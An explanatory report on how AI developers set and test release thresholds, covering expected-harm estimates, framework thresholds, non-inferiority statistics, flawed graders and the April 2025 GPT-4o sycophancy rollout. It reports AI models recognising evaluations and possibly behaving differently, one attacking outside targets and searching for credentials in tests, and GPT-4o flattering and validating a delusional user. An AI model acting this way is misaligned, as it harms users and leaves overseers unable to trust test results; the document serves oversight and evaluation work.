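Ransomware attacks on large companies illustrate the calculation. The baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. The calculation assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 5,000 extra attempts and that 60% of these would succeed. It also assumes that existing attackers would cause the same losses as before, so those losses cancel out when the baseline is subtracted. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security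 Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten calculations of this kind add up to $67.9 billion a year for a public API. Other forms of release give very different totals:

| Form of release | Added harm per year | Low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
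| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The low and high estimates reflect uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

Anterola and colleagues compared these totals with a reference line of $1 billion, a figure from the California law SB-53, which uses it for the damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. They concluded that, as of June 2026, public access to the most advanced models was above the line even with ordinary safeguards, and only internal use was clearly below it. Limiting access to vetted customers could be enough to get below the line if independent audits showed that it cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion).

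They also warn against using the parameters, which are their own illustrative estimates, in release decisions without independent validation. The exposure factors, which determine the result for vetted customers, have no cited source. The calculation also leaves out everything AI does for defenders. They estimate that about $18 billion of added harm from a public API would remain even if better defences cancelled out all the extra low-skill attacks.

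The calculation also distinguishes poorly between models, which is a bigger weakness. Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks, such as phishing, and the estimate for those stays the same however well the model does on the simulated network. A model that never completed the 32-step attack would still come out at $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference line. So the $1 billion line would also have ruled out public access to much weaker models. Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold based on the simulated attack instead of the dollar figures, with stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole attack at all, which no model before 2026 had done.

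The invented developer has not yet justified its ceiling, but it could do so with a small version of the method. Suppose that the main harm is fraud and that the product receives a million requests a year for help with scams. Suppose also that one harmful answer in 500 leads to a scam that would otherwise have failed, and that the average victim loses $2,000. Each percentage point of harmful compliance then means 10,000 harmful answers, 20 extra victims and $40,000 in losses a year. If the developer will accept at most $150,000 in losses a year, the harmful rate must stay at or below 3.75%.

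The result is only as reliable as the guesses. If one answer in 250 leads to a scam, the limit should be half as high. But the calculation does show that harm depends on the number of requests, which a percentage alone doesn't show. If requests double, the same 3.75% rate does twice the harm, and keeping losses at $150,000 would require a rate below 1.9%. By the same calculation, a product with a tenth of the requests could comply with more than a third of them, which few developers would defend. Expected harm is therefore more useful for setting and checking a ceiling than for replacing it.

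### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it requires before release. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold adds to what the developer must do before release, but it doesn't automatically stop the release the way exceeding the 3.0% ceiling does.

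OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong enough safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too, and the 2025 text required it to halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

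A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, as the aviation figure does, and these depend on more than a model's abilities. A model has the same abilities whether a hundred vetted firms or a hundred million people use it, but the risk is very different. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often leave out such circumstances, including who is likely to attack and how. Developers then find it hard to say how strong a safeguard needs to be, because they haven't tied the safeguard to any particular accident.

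On the other hand, a developer can test a model's capabilities before release, whereas risk estimates depend on guesses like the exposure factors above. Anterola and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, use risk estimates to set capability thresholds and then test models against those thresholds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly suggests sorting systems into tiers by expected harm, with set precautions for each tier. It argues that having to define an "unacceptable" level makes people decide how much risk they will accept.

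Under capability thresholds, an improvement in quality can also make stronger safeguards necessary. Finding software flaws is useful work, for example, and a model can cross a cybersecurity threshold just by getting better at it. The developer can't then use that improvement to justify weaker safeguards.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which company's framework applies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often, but Anthropic's framework then had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the model triggered nothing in it. Google DeepMind did have a threshold, but defined it by the additional harm a model would cause. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching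 Google DeepMind's threshold. A company without a threshold can still be careful, but outsiders cannot hold it to a stated limit.

Vaguely worded thresholds cause similar problems. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic found its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons too loosely worded to judge with confidence in the safety report for its model Claude Opus 4.7.

### Acceptance criteria and safety margins in the EU code

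The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, leaves the acceptable level of risk to each developer but prescribes how to define it. For each large-scale risk, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, the developer sets out tiers based on what a model can do, and may also use the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

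The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It must do the same for the overall risk, although the code gives no formula for combining risks. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The code also requires a safety margin, which is the gap between the most risk a developer would accept and the level at which it acts. The margin has to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests failing to bring out everything it can do, and people getting round the safeguards. The code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

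For the invented developer, the calculation above gave a limit of 3.75%. If its testers find only about four fifths of the harmful compliance that determined users would get, the test result must stay below 0.8 × 3.75%, or 3.0%. This ceiling already includes the margin for what the testers miss. The candidate's test result of 3.4% implies a true rate of about 4.25%, which is over the limit, although somebody in the release review may point out that 3.4% is below 3.75%.

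Developers can also leave a margin by acting before the evidence is conclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI's early tests of Astra could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Had the company waited for proof, work on Astra could have continued for weeks under weaker controls. OpenAI had also treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk in 2025 without definitive evidence. Developers who leave this kind of margin will sometimes adopt safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

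### Who sets the numbers, and by when

OpenAI sets its thresholds internally. Under the 2025 framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how severe harm could occur, and the capability thresholds are derived from these accounts. The group also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and another before its public release. The EU code doesn't require outside involvement either. A developer must state whether governments or other outside bodies influence its decision to proceed, but it may answer that they don't.

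Even without outsiders, a company can make it hard to change a threshold quietly. Protom keeps its thresholds in a file with numbered versions and saves a copy with every test run, so anyone can later see which limits applied to which candidate. The fixed safety floor isn't in that file, so adjusting a project's settings can't remove it. The European Commission's text requires similar records for whole frameworks, with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Such records are useful when a framework changes just as models reach its limits, as was happening at OpenAI in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the invented release, the team that built the candidate could propose a new ceiling, but someone outside the team should have to approve it, and it should normally apply only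 to later candidates.

The code requires a developer to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. That is late for setting a threshold, because the developer will probably have seen most of the test results by then. To keep the results from influencing the threshold, a developer has to set it before anyone runs the candidate's safety tests. Many companies test throughout training, so they may have to set it before training ends.

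The developer has to settle the details of the test on the same date. Anterola and colleagues want the number of attempts and the computing budget set in advance, because models get further in the simulated attack when they can use more computing power. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack on the smaller budget might do so on the larger one. The invented developer likewise has to specify which 1,000 requests it will use, how many times it will try each one and who will judge the answers. Otherwise a team could pass by choosing an easier test, without changing the 3.0% ceiling.

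## Testing whether a release candidate meets a threshold

The hypothetical developer has fixed its ceiling and its 1,000 requests. In the first test, the candidate gives 26 harmful answers, a rate of 2.6%. That appears to pass, but another 1,000 requests of the same kind would have given a slightly different rate. A model that complies with 3.4% of such requests in the long run will score 2.6% or lower by chance in about one test in eleven.

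A confidence bound shows how far chance could have moved the score from the long-run rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest long-run rate that would still produce a score this low at least 5% of the time. For 26 in 1,000, the upper bound is about 3.6% and the matching lower bound is about 1.8%. The 3.0% ceiling lies between them, so the test does not establish whether the candidate meets it.

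### Why "no significant regression" is not a pass

Developers often describe such results as "no statistically significant regression", meaning that chance could easily explain any worsening they saw. Used as a release rule, this standard stops a candidate only when the test shows that it is too harmful, which a small test often can't do. A non-inferiority test instead passes a candidate only if the upper bound on its harm is below the limit. The method comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin.

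With a 3.0% ceiling and a 5% risk of error, the two rules allow very different numbers of harmful answers:

| Requests in the test | Most harmful answers allowed if only a significant breach fails | Most allowed by a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 (6.0%) | 0 |
| 1,000 | 39 (3.9%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| 10,000 | 328 (3.3%) | 271 (2.7%) |

A developer can get a worse model approved under the first rule by testing it less, whereas less testing makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

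Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write the two rules for comparisons with the current model. Let *D* be the measured change in a safety score (negative if the candidate is worse), *ε* the largest drop the developer will tolerate, and *σ* the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in *D*. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645:

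*no detected harm: D + z·σ ≥ −ε*

*non-inferiority: D − z·σ ≥ −ε*

Only one sign differs. But if the true drop is 0.20, the tolerance 0.05 and the standard error 0.10, the first rule releases the candidate 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. In one of their simulations, with 32 separate categories, the first rule released a harmful candidate in 99.7% of trials and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%. (That candidate was only just over the limit, with a drop of 0.022 where 0.020 was allowed, so the 56% is the more worrying figure.)

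The weaker rule appears in real safety reports. OpenAI's report on the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gives it a score of 0.906 for safe answers to difficult prompts about extremism, compared with 0.943 for the model it replaced. The report calls the two scores comparable because the difference was not statistically significant, although the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. Those scores would fit a test set of just 53 conversations, with three unsafe answers from the old model and five from the new one. If the set was that small, the new model's true rate of unsafe answers on such prompts could be as high as 19%.

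Small tests are just as weak when critics run them. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, many of them about suicide and eating disorders, and the older GPT-4o to 52. According to Futurism, the campaign group CCDH ran the test, and OpenAI replied that it missed improvements made in early October. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in the rate of harmful answers runs from a 3-point decrease to a 22-point increase. The result doesn't prove that GPT-5 was worse on such prompts, but it would be a very poor basis for releasing it as no worse.

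### How much testing a pass takes

The hypothetical developer runs a second test with 10,000 new requests, and the candidate gives 340 harmful answers, which is the 3.4% rate in the original comparison. The lower bound is now about 3.1%, so the candidate does exceed the threshold, and the 2.6% was due to chance.

If the candidate's true rate had been 2.6%, the developer would have needed about 11,000 requests for an 80% chance of showing that it was below 3.0%. A candidate at 2.0% would need only about 1,600, because its rate is further from the ceiling. Safe models often fail non-inferiority tests when the sample is small. The current model, which gave 20 harmful answers in 1,000, would only just have passed, and a model with a true rate of 2.0% would fail a test of that size about 44% of the time.

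Counting requests can also overstate the evidence. Test writers often produce many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, dividing the total number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*, where *m* is the number of variants of each basic request and *r* is the correlation between their results. If the developer wrote 40 basic requests with 25 variants each, and the correlation was 0.1, its 1,000 requests would be worth about 294 independent ones. New kinds of request therefore add more information than extra variants, though variants are easy to write.

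Reviewers comparing a release candidate with the current model can use fewer requests if they give both models the same ones, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, because a request that is hard for both then adds less noise to the difference. However, a comparison proves less than a test against a ceiling. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often argue that an AI system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody ever certified the baseline as safe.

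### When a test finds no failures

For rare harms, the best possible result is zero failures, which is easy to over-read. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p = 3 / n*

Under the rule of three, zero failures in 3,000 trials supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but not a lower one. Kaur calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports that the defence admitted none of 320 harmful prompts. It gives an upper bound of 1.2%, using a slightly more cautious formula, and warns against reading the printed 0.0 as a guarantee.

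A clean test, in which the harm never occurs, is good evidence against common harms. If a harm occurs in 1% of trials, a test of 299 trials has less than a 5% chance of missing it. If it occurs in one in 10,000, the test needs 29,956 trials. Kaur sets 100,000 trials as a feasible maximum and finds that, when comparing a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 with one half as high, even a clean test of that size would not double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

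Developers can get around this problem by using skilled attackers. Suppose a team of experts can get a dangerous answer out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by that team then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. To measure the real rates, a developer would have to have the team attack one model that certainly has the dangerous ability and one that lacks it. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a check.

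### Averages, many measures and repeated tries

A separate ceiling for poisons keeps the pooled rate from hiding failures on poison requests, but it also needs its own sample. The developer's test included 50 poison requests, which is too few to show a failure rate below 3.0%, because even zero failures in 50 leaves an upper bound of 5.8%. Getting the bound below 3.0% would take 99 poison requests with no failures.

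A release candidate can misbehave much less overall and still get worse in one category. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff to predict how GPT-6 Astra would behave in use. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and milder flags were also rarer overall. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

Statisticians usually correct for running many tests at once by demanding stronger evidence, because otherwise one of the tests is likely to give a false alarm. Whether release decisions need this correction depends on what the tests are for. If a candidate must pass every one of 32 non-inferiority tests, no correction is necessary. A candidate that is unsafe in one category can get through only by passing that category's test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5% regardless of the other 31 results.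 But demanding stronger evidence of harm makes the "no detected harm" rule even more lenient. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the harmful candidate was released under this rule in 92.7% of trials with a single category, and even more often with 32.

Requiring a candidate to pass every measure makes safe candidates fail more often. With 20 independent measures and a 95% chance of passing each, a safe candidate would pass them all only 36% of the time. A developer therefore has to limit the number of measures that can block a release or test heavily on each one.

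Repeated tests need a correction. If the developer looked only at the score and not the bound, a candidate with a true rate of 3.4% would have a 28% chance of scoring 3.0% or less on 1,000 requests, and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in three tests. Tests that use the bound can also pass a candidate that is over the limit if a team tries enough versions of a model. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 simulated candidates, all slightly over the limit, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A simpler solution is to choose one candidate using separate development data and then test it once. If it fails and the team changes it, the next test needs new requests, because the team now knows which of the old ones the model failed.

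Stopping a test as soon as the score looks good is another way of taking repeated tries. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses confidence bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops. The old and new models run on the same live inputs, and people label only those on which the two disagree, since the new model can't be worse where they agree. Among tests that needed any labels, the median was 327, against 2,906 when inputs were labelled at random. The method would suit an update to a filter that either allows or blocks a request, but it doesn't cover open-ended answers that a judge has to assess, such as those in the invented test.

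### Graders that err

The counts so far assume that the grader, often another language model, makes no mistakes. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), human labellers found harm in 146 of 5,000 judgements. An automated grader missed 76 of those and raised 233 false alarms. It was right more than 93% of the time, mainly because most answers were harmless.

If a grader catches a share *s* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, a true rate *p* shows up as

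*measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)*

If a grader caught 75% of harmful answers and never flagged harmless ones, the candidate's measured rate of harmful answers would be about 2.6% instead of 3.4%. In a test of 10,000 requests, the grader would flag about 255 answers, and the candidate would pass a non-inferiority test. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. If a grader caught every harmful answer but also flagged 1% of harmless ones, the current model's measured rate would rise from 2.0% to 3.0%, and an acceptable model would fail.

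Some graders miss harm more often than they raise false alarms, and others do the reverse, so the direction of error can't be assumed. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a grader missed harm in 26 of 270 answers and raised ten false alarms. A grader in *SARSteer* (2025) missed harm in three of 500 answers and raised 43 false alarms. Accuracy also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit material such as violence.

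Reviewers can have people label some of the answers, estimate *s* and *f* from those labels, and solve the equation for *p*. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) turns this into a formal test of whether a model's rate of unsafe answers exceeds a threshold, by combining a sample that people have labelled with one that only the grader has labelled. The final bound must also account for the uncertainty in *s* and *f*, which can be large. A random sample of 500 of the candidate's answers would contain about 17 harmful ones, too few to distinguish a grader that catches 75% of harmful answers from one that catches 90%. Adding answers already known to be harmful helps, provided they resemble what the candidate writes.

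### Tests unlike real use

Test results apply to real use only if the test's requests resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference may be appropriate, since the queries came from ordinary use and a test meant to imitate attackers should look different. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

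Test results also depend on the model's settings and the number of tries. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), the same model gave no harmful outputs at one temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) and four at another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) took 20 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model. A single answer disagreed with the majority verdict on about 7.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. Attackers can also ask again. If every try had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 40% of the time. The security company Gray Swan therefore counted how often at least one of 15 attacks worked, and found 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

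Two tests sometimes give conflicting results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers 9.9% of the time, significantly more often than its predecessor (3.3%). OpenAI saw no such increase in a trial with real users, released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Here again, failing to detect harm doesn't rule it out. An upper bound on the increase among real users would have been much more reassuring.

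Other failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, so the company paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. A small trial with little at stake and a quick way to stop it can find problems that nobody thought to test for. It can't rule out rare problems, because the rule of three applies to trials too.

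### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it realises it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found rates of 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum in its own tests for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three days it had for the work, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

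A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it expects a grader, or carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, but the institute could not yet tell how far that explained the attacks.

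Reviewers can check whether a result holds when they exclude cases where the model showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI did this for the replayed tasks, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This evidence is useful but limited, because a model can notice a test without saying so in its reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's. Making tests realistic helps more. OpenAI asked another model to tell replayed sessions from genuine ones, and it mistook Astra's replayed session for the genuine one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When a model often shows awareness and the tests are unrealistic, reviewers should give a good score little weight but still look for an explanation for a bad one.

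### When the launch date arrives first

After the first test, the verdict on the hypothetical candidate was "unknown". If the launch date had been a week away, the reviewers could have used the time to collect fresh requests or better labels, whichever would narrow the bound faster. Reviewers should plan for a second test before running the first, and divide the 5% error allowance between the two. Otherwise, they could keep retesting after inconclusive results until the model passes.

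If the result is still unclear when the release decision is due, there are good reasons to treat it as a fail. The developer chooses how much to test and when to launch, so a rule that lets unclear results pass rewards it for testing late and little. A model is usually already in service, which is why Zhang and colleagues' procedure returns the current version whenever the evidence falls short. The two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one, are also rarely equally harmful, and Kaur derives how strong the evidence must be from their relative harm. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful and the reviewers start with even odds, they should release only when the odds against the model being unsafe reach 100 to 1. Reaching those odds takes 915 clean trials when distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 when distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%.

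The rule will hold back good models. In Zhang and colleagues' small experiment with handwritten digits, one set of updates improved average accuracy, but with only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, every proposed update failed and the old model stayed. A small company may not be able to afford 10,000 labelled answers for each release. A lower standard of proof would be reasonable for crude jokes, as long as the developer sets it before the test. The case for keeping the current model by default is also much weaker if that model has never passed the same test, because keeping it is then risky too.

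If the result is "unknown" for a minor or common harm, testing more prompts will settle it. For a catastrophic harm that might occur once in a million uses, no feasible number of prompts will. A developer that treats "unknown" as a fail therefore has to say in advance what other evidence it would accept, such as failed attacks by experts who have succeeded against similar models.

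## Putting the conflict in front of the people who decide

The hypothetical developer now knows that its candidate exceeds the ceiling. The people deciding on the release may not know, or may have seen the figure only as one line among sixty in a slide deck. How the evidence reaches them can determine their decision before anyone debates it. One well-documented case is an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 although some of its testers had doubts.

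### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation of what went wrong. In about a year, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model.

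The April update changed how OpenAI handled user feedback, memory and newer data. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the existing check on flattery. OpenAI had a good reason to try that signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also found that the memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct how OpenAI chose the model. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. The share of people who returned daily or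 weekly had become an important measure at the company.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a "vibe check". A team member said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a release test. So the reviewers had good results from the fixed test sets and the A/B test, but some experienced people felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

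The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Others reported more serious cases. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) lists one in which a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its longer account of 2 May, the company said the launch was "the wrong call".

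The rollback also traded safety against quality. OpenAI restored a version released in late March, which staff called GG, and described it as more balanced. It probably was more balanced than HH, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. The company kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Neither of its two public explanations mentioned that choice.

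### Why the warning lost to the numbers

Reviewers had numbers from the A/B test but only impressions from the expert testers. They could put the A/B result on a slide, compare it with the last update and defend it afterwards. The testers' "slightly off" had no unit, threshold or earlier value to compare it with. OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", wording that already tilts the decision toward release.

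The numbers were also much weaker evidence than they looked, because flattery improves an A/B result. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, that testers object to 60% of those updates and 10% of the others, and that users favour 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the others. The testers' objection then multiplies the odds that an update is sycophantic by six, and the good A/B result multiplies them by another 1.125 (90% divided by 80%). If the two signals are otherwise independent, the probability that the update is sycophantic rises from 10% to about 43%. As long as users like sycophantic updates at least as much as other ones, their approval can't count against the testers' warning.

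Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy in HH. These accounts could both be true, since a chat channel isn't a test report. If the employees are right, people inside the company had correctly named the problem before the launch, but it still reached the people making the decision as a feeling.

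OpenAI had also written a rule against sycophancy into its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. Running one of those sets would probably have taken days. It might not have caught this particular kind of flattery, but it would have given the testers a numerical measure of sycophancy.

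### Lawsuits, and what became of the promises

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight for hands-on testing, an early trial for volunteers, and notes on the known faults of each update.

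OpenAI has kept some of this. In its GPT-5 safety report, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, it wrote that it had trained the model to be less sycophantic because changes to the system prompt have a more limited effect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added test sets, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the default model of 15 August 2025 with its replacement of 3 October. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that undesirable responses fell by 65–80%.

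The evidence on blocking is mixed. OpenAI did what the promise called for when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's overreach. The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to reconcile with the promise, because OpenAI released it despite its worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm. The trial with real users that reassured the company checked for unsafe answers as well as user satisfaction, so OpenAI did not simply repeat its 2025 mistake. But it again let good results from live use outweigh a warning from an indirect measure, though it did publish the bad result.

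Outsiders can't check much more than this. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification. It also asked who had approved the April update and what threshold the model had to meet. OpenAI's two accounts contain neither answer.

The lawsuits have so far added little about the April decision. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o encouraged the delusions of a man with bipolar disorder before he attempted suicide. It quotes OpenAI's apology for "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers as an admission. But the attempt was on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update OpenAI apologised for, so the apology is weak evidence about the version he used, although Altman's remark about earlier updates gives the allegation some support. The Florida Attorney General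 (2026) also quotes the apology, but otherwise concentrates on GPT-4o's launch in 2024.

More may come out through legal action. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded documents from OpenAI on "sycophantic" behaviour, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Eight more states sued the company in October 2026, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

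OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* reports that company officials said they did so partly because the model's harmful effects were difficult to contain. The same article describes a user who says the model talked him out of suicide. The quality people valued and the harm others suffered seem to have had the same source, so reviewers need to see both.

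### Preparing the review

A developer can do several things to stop a conflict from disappearing on its way to the decision. None of them is expensive.

Reviewers should see safety and quality results in the same table, without a combined score, because an average can rise even when the candidate breaks a limit. Each row should show the current model's result, the candidate's result, the limit and the confidence bounds. Traffic-light colours can also hide differences, because a result just over the limit and one far over it may both be red.

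Whoever ran the tests should state each missed threshold in one sentence that includes the number. "The candidate complied with 3.4% of harmful test requests, and the ceiling is 3.0%" is clearer than "Safety is broadly in line with the previous model, with a slight regression in compliance," which could describe the same result but omits the missed threshold. Each near miss also needs a sentence. A near miss can be defined in practice as any result whose confidence bounds include the threshold.

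A missing test should count as a result. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so gaps in testing are easy to overlook. One way to find these gaps is to go through the developer's written rules for the model and mark every rule that has no test. In April 2025, this would have turned up a rule against sycophancy that had no test.

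Testers' impressions should go into the record as numbered findings, each with a few example conversations and the name of someone who must answer it before the decision. An acceptable answer might be a fix, a test that fails to reproduce the problem, or a reason why it doesn't matter. This doesn't give testers a veto, and it shouldn't, because experienced people find something odd about the tone of nearly every new model. But the people making the decision would still see any finding that nobody had answered.

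The developer can also turn many impressions into numbers quickly. In an afternoon, it could show ten testers a pair of unlabelled answers each, one from the current model and one from the candidate, and ask which flatters the user more. If the two models were equally flattering, nine or more of the ten would pick the candidate only about 1% of the time. A result of six or seven would be inconclusive, and the developer would need more testers or more pairs.

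Someone who is not responsible for the launch should write the case against it. The writer needs the same data as the launch team and enough time to use it, and ideally believes the case. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who played devil's advocate prompted less original thinking in a group than people who really disagreed. A developer should therefore look first for somebody who already has doubts, such as a member of the Model Behavior team in OpenAI's case, and assign the role only if nobody does.

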